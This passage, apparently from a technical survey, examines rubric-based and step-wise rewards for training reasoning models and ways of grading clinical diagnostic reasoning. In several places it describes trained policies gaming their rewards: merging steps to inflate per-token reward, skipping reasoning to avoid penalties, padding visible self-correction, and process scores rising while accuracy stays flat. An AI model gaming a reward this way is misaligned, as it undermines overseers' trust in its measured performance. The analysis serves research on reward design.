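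The teacher and the judge were the same model here, so a stronger teacher can't explain the gain, but other differences might. The version with the list condensed each solution and then checked it in two passes, while the version without it used a single prompt. The test also measured whether the judge could predict a wrong final answer, so it provides little evidence about false positives. Experiments by Jia and colleagues also support using rubrics, since adding them to a judge improved training more than adding the judge had. Rubrics probably help in their own right, but how much they contributed to the RRM is unknown.

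### Checking the grader's reasons

The training reward for the RRM depends only on the total score. If the RRM scores a solution 7 because of an error that doesn't exist, and Gemini scored it 7 because of a real one, the RRM still receives the full reward.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a model that grades mathematical proofs, using the same three-level rubric for every proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs for problems drawn from a collection of 17,503, and the verifier was trained to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert's score.

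To check the analysis, the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier. Experts graded the verifier's analyses on whether the issues it listed were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The verifier's reward then became

R = format × score accuracy × analysis quality

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that also predicts 0.5 but reports an algebra mistake that isn't in the proof has perfect score accuracy. If the meta-verifier rates the verifier's analysis 0, the whole reward is now 0.

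After the verifier was trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. Independent expert ratings would be stronger evidence of the improvement, because the quality figures came from the same meta-verifier used in training.

The team used the verifier to reward a proof-writing policy. The policy must also grade its own proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A policy that writes a worthless proof can therefore receive 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof is worthless, but it receives nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

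Chen and colleagues discuss this work alongside methods that credit individual steps. The verifier examines key steps in its analysis, but the policy receives a single score for the whole proof.

### Reward models that fall behind the policy

Yuan and colleagues kept the RRM unchanged while the policy trained against it. They warn that a fixed model may undervalue valid reasoning that a better policy produces later. It may also miss new errors, since it learned mostly from the mistakes of a weaker policy.

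As the policy improves, its proofs contain subtler errors, and Shao and colleagues retrain their verifier on these proofs. Experts need more and more time to label them, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and several runs of the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a problem. An analysis counts as valid if most of those runs agree with it. If enough analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is valid, it gets a 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or discards them.

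This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give a figure. The procedure relies on the observation that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. It can't catch an error that the verifier never reports, so a proof with such an error enters the training data labelled as perfect. Repeated rounds could then make the verifier's blind spot harder to remove.

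According to human experts who graded its proofs, the final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For these contests it started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The results depend on that computing effort and on a strong base model, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier or the retraining contributed. In a separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system's own verifier graded the proofs, which makes its lead there less convincing.

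### Generic dimensions

Writing a rubric for each problem takes effort, and a poor one can mislead the reward model. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three dimensions for every problem. Its method, called the Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM), combines scores from existing models but doesn't train a new one.

- Confidence is how probable the policy found its own words, averaged over the reasoning and summed over the answer.
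- Relevance is how well the reasoning fits the question, any supplied documents and the answer, according to a model that ranks texts.
- Coherence is the logical consistency and general quality of the reasoning, according to an existing reward model with 70 billion parameters.

The method doesn't require an answer key or dividing the reasoning into steps. To test it, the researchers had three models produce several responses to each question in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for choosing the better response. For each question, they picked the highest-scoring response and checked its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

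| Model | Random choice | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | All three, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.17 | 65.44 | 72.32 | 78.55 | 78.57 |
| R1-Distil-Llama-8B | 63.46 | 63.10 | 66.76 | 76.35 | 76.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.87 | 83.20 | 85.10 | 85.54 | 85.65 |

Coherence alone did almost as well as all three dimensions together, and confidence alone did worse than choosing at random. Wang, Su and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are complementary, but judging by the table, nearly all of the benefit came from the large reward model that scores coherence. That model gives a single overall score with no criteria to inspect, so the DRM is less transparent than its three named dimensions make it appear. As with the RRM and its teacher, most of the DRM's success may come from a very capable grader.

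The team also used the scores for training. For each question, they took the best-scoring and worst-scoring of 20 responses and trained the policy to prefer the best, without using the answer key. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 8.8 points on a set of 500 MATH problems and by 7.1 on a test of predicting what code does. This worked better than training on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. Some of the advantage may come from sharper contrast, because the DRM pairs came from opposite ends of a ranking, while the team chose the correct and incorrect pairs at random.

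### Towards separate scores for each step

The RRM, DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier and the DRM all grade a solution as a whole. A reward model could instead learn to grade each step against written criteria, and several projects from 2026 have some of the parts needed for this.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* applies criteria to individual steps but relies on a judge for the grades, as does *FaithMed* (2026) in medicine. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) trains a reward model to score individual steps without written criteria. Its labels favor steps that bring the model closer to the known answer. On ProcessBench, this reward separated correct steps from incorrect ones better than a reward based on sampled continuations. It still depends on an answer key and gives no reason for a low score.

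Other projects train a grader to apply criteria to whole responses instead of individual steps. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that writes a rubric, compares two responses on each criterion, and chooses the better response. Its training checks the verdict on each criterion as well as the final choice, which addresses the same weakness that the meta-verifier addresses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also trains its grader on each criterion separately, but does not check the written explanation.

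*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics and keeps the judge fixed. The writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric scores the response people preferred above the other response, and 0 otherwise. A rubric could earn that reward by focusing on an incidental difference between the two responses, so the paper measures faithfulness to the task separately.

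These projects test different abilities, such as recognising a false step or predicting which response people prefer, so their results don't show which design would grade reasoning best.

Labeling data for a step-level rubric model may not require the estimated 200 calls per problem. The judge that Xie and colleagues used reads a whole solution at once, so ten solutions would need about ten calls. But the judge sometimes matched a criterion to a different step than the researchers did, and a model trained on its labels would learn from those disputed matches.

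## Using step grades to train the policy

Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it rewards wrong steps when the final answer is right and penalises sound steps when the final answer is wrong. Step grades can correct this if training applies each grade to the tokens in that step and weights it sensibly against the final-answer reward.

### Credit for the wrong steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* measured the problem on the 1,000 Qwen3-8B solutions mentioned earlier. A judge marked every step as correct or incorrect.

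| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Total steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong | All correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, though this figure depends on carrying errors forward, as noted earlier.

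The harm is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. An outcome reward makes a step more likely on balance if the step appears mostly in correct solutions. In 100 rollouts that Xie and colleagues sampled during training, correct solutions met 74.2% of the SUGGEST items and wrong ones met 24.7%. An outcome reward therefore already favors the key steps on average, though inefficiently.

### From criteria to advantages

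Xie and colleagues call their training method Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR). For each criterion, the judge gives a verdict and a step number, and a program turns these into advantages.

Each criterion first gets a signed score, δ, from the budgets described earlier. The score is positive for a SUGGEST or BONUS criterion that the solution meets, negative for a PITFALL that it falls into, and 0 otherwise.

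The program then adds up the scores attached to step k of rollout i:

dₖᵢ = Σ δⱼ

Next, it compares this total with the totals for the same step number in the other rollouts:

oₖᵢ = (dₖᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation cover only the rollouts in which the judge attached at least one criterion to step k. The result is 0 if there is only one such rollout or if they all tie.

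Finally, every token in the step gets the sum of an outcome advantage and this step offset:

advantage = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation + oₖᵢ

Here rᵢ is the outcome reward, weighted 90% on a correct answer and 10% on following the format. Its mean and standard deviation come from the outcome rewards alone, so errors in the rubric grades can't shift the baseline for right and wrong answers.

### The ball problem again

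Suppose the policy's three rollouts are the earlier answers to the ball problem. Answer A derives 2/5 properly, B counts the blue balls and writes 2/5, and C is correct until it simplifies 8/20 to 4/5. The rubric has four SUGGEST items worth 0.2 each. A and C each have four steps, one per criterion, while B has a single step. If we ignore the format reward, the outcome advantages are +0.71 for A and B and −1.41 for C.

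In step 1, A and C score 0.2. If the judge attaches at least one failed criterion to B's only step, B scores 0, and the offsets are +0.71 for A and C and −1.41 for B. In steps 2 and 3, A and C tie at 0.2, so the offset is 0. In step 4, A scores 0.2 and C scores 0, for offsets of +1 and −1. The total advantages are:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | +0.71 | | −1.41 |
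| 3 | +0.71 | | −1.41 |
| 4 | +1.71 | | −2.41 |

B's total has changed from +0.71 to −0.71, so training now discourages an unsound solution that an outcome reward would have encouraged. C's false step gets the largest penalty, which also seems right. But C's correct calculations in steps 2 and 3 still get −1.41, as they would under an outcome reward, because A did them equally well. C's first step gets a smaller penalty only because B's first step was worse.

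The offset therefore measures whether a step is better than its counterparts, not whether it is correct. In a solution with a wrong answer, a sound step is penalized less only if other rollouts did worse at that point. SRaR therefore reduces the misplaced blame described in the diagnosis but doesn't remove it.

B might also avoid its penalty, because the instructions allow the judge to report that no step is relevant to a criterion. That would be a reasonable verdict on all four criteria here, and B would then have no offset and keep its +0.71. A solution that skips the reasoning entirely can thus avoid a penalty more easily than one that attempts the reasoning and fails.

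Matching steps by number is another weakness. Suppose two solvers both reach 2/5 correctly. The first writes the four steps above, and the second meets the first two criteria in a single step. Step 1 scores 0.2 for the first solver and 0.4 for the second, so the offsets are −1 and +1. Both answers are right, so the outcome advantages are 0, and training makes the first solver's flawless step 1 less likely because it contains less. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could pack several operations into one step, but argue that this would make the grades coarser without inflating the reward. In this example, it does inflate the reward. *FaithMed*, which trains models to search for medical evidence, instead compares steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence.

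Normalisation also removes much of the difference between important and minor criteria. If a step has only one criterion, its offsets are the same whether the criterion is worth 0.2 or 1.0. Xie and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per problem. If seven meet the criterion and the judge wrongly fails the eighth, that rollout's step gets an offset of −2.65, as large as the penalty for being the only wrong answer in the group. Such mistakes are not rare, since the judge and two of the researchers agreed on 89.3% of 664 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76.

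### Accuracy after training

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO, and both rubric methods build on its settings. The whole-response version is the Rubrics as Rewards baseline, which uses the same criteria and judge as the other rubric method.

| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
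| No training | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Outcome, GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| Outcome, DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric, whole response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Rubric, each step | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Adding the rubric as a single score improved on DAPO by 1.70 points for the smaller model and 0.75 points for the larger one. Applying it to individual steps added a further gain more than twice as large for both models, so most of the benefit came from using the grades step by step.

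Xie and colleagues report that the smaller model gained more on benchmarks with longer solutions, with a correlation of 0.91 across six benchmarks. This makes sense if the method works by separating good steps from bad ones. The larger model doesn't show the same pattern. It gained 6.62 points on Minerva, which had the shortest solutions (1.6 steps on average), but only 0.83 on AIME 2025, where solutions averaged 3.6 steps. Its gains were below one point on four of the six benchmarks. The two large gains were on benchmarks with one attempt per problem, compared with 32 on AIME.

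The method doesn't seem to need a strong judge. The smaller policy averaged 71.00 when Qwen3-4B replaced the usual judge, gpt-oss-20b, and 70.86 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. Both scores are above the whole-response baseline.

In programming, where unit tests provide the outcome reward, the gains were smaller. Step-wise rewards beat whole-response rewards on all four benchmarks, by 0.18 to 1.47 points. Compared with DAPO, they scored 1.86 points higher on LiveCodeBench, almost the same on two benchmarks, and 0.65 points lower on the fourth. Step grades may add little if the outcome reward is already informative.

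Without normalisation across rollouts, average accuracy fell to 56.76, and the policy put all its reasoning under one heading. Merging steps raises the reward per token, because four criteria worth 0.2 each give every token 0.2 if they are spread over four steps, but 0.8 if they share one. A criterion that every rollout meets also adds a positive advantage to all of them, although it doesn't distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. Normalisation cancels these shared scores and weakens, but doesn't eliminate, the incentive to merge steps.

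Separating the outcome and rubric parts seems much less important. A version that merged them into one reward before assigning it to steps averaged 72.06, 0.47 points below the full method, and did as well or better on four of the six benchmarks. The offset is still part of the total advantage, so Xie and colleagues go too far in claiming that the separation prevents a rollout from raising that total by gaming the rubric. In the ball problem, the offset was large enough to reverse the effect of a right answer.

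### Reasoning quality and looping

Accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whether the reasoning improved, so Xie and colleagues had a language-model judge grade each step of one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. After step-wise training, 14 of 30 solutions (46.7%) had a right answer and no incorrect steps, compared with 10 of 29 (34.5%) after whole-response training. With so few solutions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

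All 14 of the step-wise policy's correct answers had entirely correct steps, compared with 10 of the other policy's 12. The untrained model's four correct answers also had no incorrect steps, although the paper describes the step-wise policy as the only one for which this was true. The judge also saw the right answer, which may have made it more lenient towards steps that led to it.

The evidence about looping is stronger because it covers 960 solutions, 32 for each problem. A policy loops when it keeps rechecking or restarting its work without settling on an answer. The researchers counted a solution as looping if it had more than 20 self-correcting phrases, restarted from step 1, repeated a step heading, or duplicated more than a tenth of its paragraphs.

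| Training | Looping solutions | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise | Self-correction phrases per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| Rubric, whole response | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| Rubric, each step | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to count the ways eight people can occupy 16 chairs in a row if nobody sits between two others. The policy trained on whole-response grades repeatedly restarted its calculation, corrected itself 63 times, and ran out of space before giving an answer. The policy trained on step grades solved the problem in three steps.

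Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards. A judge grading a whole response may give credit for visible effort such as checking, so a policy can raise its score by adding more visible effort. With separate grades for each step, the policy can finish a step and move on. On the hardest fifth of one benchmark, the step-wise policy was 13.4 points more accurate and its responses were about 40% shorter, which fits this explanation.

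However, the table doesn't show that whole-response rubrics cause looping, because the untrained model looped slightly more often than the one trained with whole-response grades. The untrained model almost never corrected itself, so it must mostly have repeated text, and training changed the form of the looping. The table also doesn't include a policy trained only on outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the self-correction comes from the rubric and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

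### How much a right answer should count

SRaR adds a step offset whether the answer is right or wrong. Other methods count the reasoning or ignore it depending on whether the answer is right. The table shows the advantage each whole response receives under several rules, using the three ball answers. Their rubric scores are 1, 0 and 0.75.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer counts | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
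| Half answer, half rubric | +1.39 | −0.46 | −0.93 |
| Full reward if every fact is right, otherwise the rubric score | +0.98 | −1.37 | +0.39 |
| Rubric worth 30%, counted only under a right answer | +1.03 | +0.32 | −1.35 |
| Rubric counted only under a right answer and normalised separately | +1.71 | −0.29 | −1.41 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which Jia and colleagues used:

r = λ × answer + (1 − λ) × rubric

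The value of λ determines how much good work can make up for a wrong answer. With λ at one half, B's reward is 0.5 and C's is 0.375. If λ is below 3/7, C scores higher than B. A weighted sum encourages partial progress on problems that the policy can't yet solve, but it also lets the policy earn part of the reward without trying to reach the right answer.

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RGR-GRPO, a method that uses factual criteria, about intermediate and final results, and process criteria, about essential steps and valid logic. In the table, criteria 2 to 4 of the ball rubric are factual and criterion 1 is about process. A solution that meets all the factual criteria gets the full reward of 1, even if it fails process criteria. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted share of all the criteria, factual and process, that it meets.

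This rule is meant to let the policy reach correct results by reasoning that the rubric didn't anticipate. It succeeds only partly, because the factual criteria still require particular intermediate results. For example, the solver who subtracts the chance of different colours from 1 still misses the full reward, but one who states 3/10, 1/10 and 2/5 gets the full reward even if the reasons given for them are false. The rule therefore encourages the policy to produce the right numbers, since its logic is checked only if one of them is wrong.

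It also gives C a positive advantage despite the wrong answer. That can be useful on hard problems, where an outcome reward often gives every rollout 0 and so provides no signal. But the policy may learn C's mistake along with its sound work, because the whole response shares one advantage.

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 questions from several subjects. Its average score was 52.3 with an outcome reward and 53.7 with the rubric reward. It was 53.5 with only the factual criteria, so the process criteria added 0.2 points. A small effect is to be expected, since the process criteria don't affect the reward whenever the facts are right.

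The full version of RGR-GRPO, which scored 55.8, also uses the rubric to guide rewriting. It shows the policy its best response and the criteria that response failed, has the policy write an improved version, and adds that version to the group. Most of the gain over the outcome reward came with this rewriting. When Xie and colleagues reimplemented RGR-GRPO for mathematics, it averaged 63.24, about four points below DAPO. This is weak evidence because it comes from a competitor's reimplementation, but it suggests that the benefits depend on the training setup.

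Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, do the reverse and reward the process only if the answer is right. Their questions require the policy to connect eight facts scattered through a very long set of documents. One chain runs from a North African people through the Marinid dynasty and the Granada War to a river, the Genil. The rubric is a list of the names along the chain, and the rubric score is the share of those names that appear in the response, divided by the highest share in the group. The reward for a right answer is

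r = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × rubric

and a wrong answer gets 0.

This rule suits criteria that a policy could meet without reasoning. If wrong answers also earned rubric credit, the policy could collect it by listing every name it found in the documents. Under the rule, the policy must answer correctly first, and the names then separate thorough solutions from lucky ones. However, a wrong answer earns nothing for good work, so C gets the same reward as a blank response. A group in which every answer is wrong still provides no training signal.

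Lin and colleagues tested the effect of restricting rubric credit to right answers on Qwen3-4B. The model averaged 53.7 over five long-document benchmarks with the outcome reward alone, 57.1 when all answers could earn rubric credit, and 59.0 when only right answers could. Rewarding the names therefore accounted for 3.4 of the 5.3 points gained, and the restriction added the other 1.9. The rubric helped the larger models less, with gains of 0.9 and 1.4 points over the outcome reward alone.

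The paper argues that the unrestricted rule taught the policy to list names. But it also reports that this policy's rubric scores were lower during training, which is hard to reconcile with listing. A simpler explanation is that giving rubric credit to wrong answers weakened the incentive to answer correctly. Weighting the rubric too heavily also reduced the benefit. With the restriction in place, the average rose from 58.3 at a weight of 0.1 to 59.0 at 0.3, then fell to 57.1 at 0.5.

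The restriction also helped reduce response length. Midway through training, many responses reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer. These responses received no reward, no matter how many names they mentioned, and the policy produced shorter responses again for a while.

At a weight of 0.3, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0, so B still gets a positive advantage and the lucky guess becomes more likely. *PAPO* (2026) avoids this by normalising the rubric scores of the correct responses among themselves and adding the result to the outcome advantage. A and B each have an outcome advantage of +0.71, to which this adds +1 for A and −1 for B, making B's total negative. With only two correct responses, though, normalising gives +1 and −1 however small the difference between their rubric scores.

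*VeriGate* (2026) relies even more on the answer, using process grades only when checking the answers provides no learning signal, for example because every rollout is wrong. When the researchers replaced the answer reward with a process reward model's score, that score rose rapidly while accuracy stayed nearly flat. *PRPO* (2026) similarly reports that training on process rewards alone can collapse, which it attributes to fluctuations in those rewards. These results support keeping answer correctness in the reward wherever an answer key exists.

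### Moving credit instead of adding it

*DRACO* offers a way to spare C's correct steps. Instead of adding an offset, it takes the advantage of the whole response and divides it among the steps:

aⱼ = A × N × wⱼ / (nⱼ × Σw)

A is the advantage of the whole response, N is the number of tokens in the response, and nⱼ is the number of tokens in step j. If A is positive, the weight wⱼ is the share of criteria citing step j that the response passed. If A is negative, wⱼ is the share of those criteria that the response failed.

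If C's advantage is −1.41 and its four steps are equally long, each step originally gets −1.41. Weighting the three correct steps by 0 and the false last step by 1 changes their advantages to 0 and −5.66, respectively. The sum over the four steps is unchanged, but the false step now accounts for all of it.

The drawback is that a step's advantage can never have the opposite sign to the whole response's advantage. A false step in a generally good response gets an advantage of 0 at worst, so training never directly discourages it. SRaR can penalise such a step, as it does with B.

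*DRACO* is designed for tasks with no answer key, so its whole-response advantage also comes from a rubric. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to complete tasks in simulated apps and tested it on three sets of tasks, including customer service for a bank. When the judge wrote criteria during training in response to the policy's attempts, dividing the credit among steps raised the average success rate from 53.3% to 55.7%. With a fixed rubric, dividing the credit lowered it from 52.7% to 52.0%. Criteria that don't fit what the policy did may point to the wrong steps, and dividing the credit then makes the error worse.

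### Reducing the weight over time

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows that adding step grades to the outcome reward at a fixed weight can make an agent worse. The researchers trained an agent to edit videos, using a judge's grades for each turn. It did worse than with the outcome reward alone on every type of task except Fine Cut. It also ran out of room before finishing in 44.1% of its rollouts, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. After 30 updates, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

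The researchers then reduced the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, so the rest of training used only the outcome reward. On Fine Cut, the agent improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes throughout. On the other three task types, it averaged 0.568 against 0.559. The process grades seem to have helped the agent get started on Fine Cut, and removing them before the outcome reward began to fall avoided the damage.

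## How grading diagnostic reasoning differs from marking an answer

Training on outcomes works when a right answer is good evidence of good work, but in diagnosis that evidence is weaker. A doctor can name the right disease and still harm the patient, or reason well from the available findings and be wrong. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which 18% of correct diagnoses and 65% of incorrect ones contained logic errors. A wrong diagnosis is therefore a warning sign, but the diagnosis alone doesn't reliably show whether the reasoning was sound.

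### A case of chest pain

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man reaches an emergency department after an hour of pressing chest pain that spreads to his left arm. His ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is normal. His first blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases over several hours, is also normal. His medication list includes sildenafil, which he took the evening before. A second troponin test three hours later will be high, and the final diagnosis will be a heart attack.

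Two models assess him before the second test. Both recommend aspirin, a repeat troponin test and monitoring in hospital. Response X diagnoses a heart attack and adds nitroglycerin for the pain. Response Y lists unstable angina as more likely and a heart attack as possible. In unstable angina, the heart is short of blood but its muscle has not died. Response Y also advises against nitroglycerin, because the drug can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in someone who has taken sildenafil within the past day.

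An answer key that lists "heart attack" gives X full marks and Y none. Most doctors would surely prefer Y, because X named the right disease before the evidence established it, and its treatment could kill the patient.

### Instruments made for clinicians

Medical educators had to grade reasoning long before AI developers did, and they built several instruments to do it. They use the term "differential diagnosis" for a list of conditions that could explain the findings, usually in order of likelihood, and "problem representation" for a short summary of what matters about the patient.

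| Instrument | What the grader examines | What earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA (2015) | Medical students' hospital admission notes | Reporting, diagnostic reasoning and decision-making |
| R-IDEA (2022) | Admission notes by doctors in specialist training | Summary of the case (0–4), differential diagnosis (0–2), explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2), explanation of the alternatives (0–2) |
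| Assessment of Reasoning Tool, or ART (2018) | A trainee's reasoning about a patient | Purposeful data gathering, problem representation, a prioritised differential, worthwhile tests, and reflection on one's own thinking |
| Key-feature problems (1995) | Answers about a written case | Only the decisions and actions that are critical in that case |
| Script concordance test | How a new finding changes the candidate's view of a hypothesis | Agreement with a panel of experts |

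In the chest-pain case, Y would probably score higher on R-IDEA for explaining the alternatives, but X would lose no marks for the nitroglycerin because R-IDEA doesn't score treatment. A key-feature problem, by contrast, could make avoiding nitroglycerin one of its few scored decisions.

The script concordance test is unusual because it has no single right answer. A question might ask how the normal first troponin result affects the likelihood of a heart attack. Suppose that, of 15 panel members, 9 choose "somewhat less likely", 3 choose "much less likely" and 3 choose "no change". The credit for an answer is

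credit = panel members who chose it / panel members who chose the most popular answer

so "somewhat less likely" earns 1, each of the other two earns 3/9, or 0.33, and "more likely" earns 0. The scoring keeps the panel's spread of opinion instead of settling it by a vote.

SCT-Bench, which McCoy, Swamy and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, gives such tests to language models. According to Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) in *CLExEval*, each question adds new information to a case, and the score depends on how well the model's revised rating matches the clinicians' ratings. This isolates how the model revises a belief, which an ordinary answer key can't measure. But the test records only a rating, not the reasoning behind it, so a model can match the panel for poor reasons, just as it can guess a diagnosis.

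In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, Kayacan Erdoğan and Babaoğlu (2024) also applied R-IDEA to language models. They gave ten cases to ten junior rheumatology residents and two versions of GPT-4, one of which had received clinical guidelines and algorithms for the conditions. Two rheumatologists scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The median score was 8.5 out of 10 for GPT-4 with the guidelines, 7.5 for GPT-4 without them and 7.0 for the residents. The difference between GPT-4 without the guidelines and the residents could have been due to chance.

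That result is dated because GPT-4 is several generations old, and the residents were in their first two years of training. The result also shows R-IDEA's limits. R-IDEA grades documentation, which language models write fluently, and a median score of 8.5 leaves little room to tell better models apart.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, combine ideas from these instruments with ideas from AI benchmarks. Their rubric, released in September 2026 and revised in October, has seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Most domains have several parts, and raters score each part from 1 to 5 against written descriptions. Before raters can use the rubric on a case, clinicians must write a key for that case that lists the findings, alternatives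 and actions that matter.

Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured whether raters using the rubric agree, whether it captures clinical reasoning, or whether it is useful in practice. Its value for now is that it makes explicit the decisions an answer key leaves hidden.

### More than one defensible path

The ball problem had several valid methods, but they all gave the answer 2/5. Two competent doctors can order different tests, rank the possibilities differently and choose different treatments, and a grader may have to accept both approaches.

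A fixed list of correct options is a poor way to grade diagnostic reasoning, as one of the largest comparisons of 2026 shows. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moved from the differential diagnosis through testing to the final diagnosis and management, with some other questions along the way. The questions asked for every option that applied. Medical students matched the models' free-text answers to the options in the manual's key, and an answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones.

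Failure rates were often above 80% on the differential diagnosis and lowest on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle too early on a single answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rates alone don't show this, because a model fails for listing one extra condition as well as for listing only one.

All-or-nothing marking also makes the failures look worse than they are. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right in about 20% of its attempts (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. The gap is less alarming, though still substantial, on the study's measure of average accuracy, which apparently gives partial credit. On that measure, the models did 21 percentage points worse on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

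The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Rao and colleagues left reasoning settings off in models that had them, so the results probably understate what these models could do.

MedThink-Bench is more flexible. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, selected 500 hard questions from public datasets and had physicians write out the reasoning steps for each. A judge model takes one expert step at a time and decides whether the model's explanation, read as a whole, supports it. The score is

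R = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

Because the judge compares each expert step with the entire explanation, a model can reorder its reasoning or spread one step over several sentences without losing marks. It still loses marks if it reasons soundly but skips a listed step. Jiang and colleagues address this problem by giving credit for a "clinically defensible equivalent", but someone has to recognise that equivalent.

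Even judging whether a diagnosis is right can require some leniency. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from physicians who accepted a diagnosis if it was close enough to the true one for appropriate treatment to begin safely. Y might well pass under that rule, since its plan for suspected unstable angina would also have been suitable for a man having a heart attack.

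### Conclusions that are only probable

The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) treats medical reasoning as a cycle of abduction, deduction and induction. In the chest-pain case, abduction means proposing diseases that could explain the pain. Deduction means working out what else should be true if the patient has one of them, such as a rising troponin level. Induction means adjusting the likelihood of each disease once the test result arrives.

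A logic solver such as Z3 is suited only to checking deductions. Before the second blood test, neither "this is a heart attack" nor "this is not a heart attack" follows from the findings, so the solver would reject both. It would also reject "a heart attack is quite likely", the most useful of the three statements. In the rubric from Jiang and colleagues, a step is valid if it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, even if the evidence doesn't entail it.

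Bayes' rule describes how far a new finding should move an opinion:

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a finding occurs in people with the disease as in people without it. Suppose the man's symptoms give him a 30% chance of a heart attack, which is odds of 0.43. If a normal troponin result this early has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, the odds fall to 0.17, or a probability of about 15%. If the later high result has a ratio of 20, the odds rise to 3.4, or about 77%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it is a mistake for a response to rule out a heart attack after the first test or to ignore that test.

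The rubric doesn't require such calculations. Reasoning scores 1 if it fails to revise the differential or revises it in the wrong direction, 2 if it substantially overreacts or underreacts, and 5 if it revises the differential in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Raters must also watch for double-counting. Sweating and pallor, for example, may both come from the same bodily response to pain, so treating them as independent clues exaggerates the evidence. Raters may find it hard to choose between a 3 and a 4 here, because doctors rarely know the likelihood ratios and would not all agree on how much to revise the differential.

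A separate part of the rubric scores expressed confidence. General advice to consult a doctor gets only 2, while naming the source of the uncertainty gets at least 3. X would score poorly here even though its answer is right, because it treats as settled something the next test has yet to show. Establishing whether a model's confidence is well calibrated, however, takes many cases with known outcomes, not a single response.

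### Judging by what was known at the time

Knowing the final diagnosis makes earlier clues look obvious. To guard against this, Jiang and colleagues set an evidence boundary, which separates the information in the case, the information the model received or obtained, and the information it used. Raters may use the full record to decide whether the model should have requested more information, but they may not expect it to know a result it had not seen. They therefore cannot mark X and Y down for failing to predict the second troponin result.

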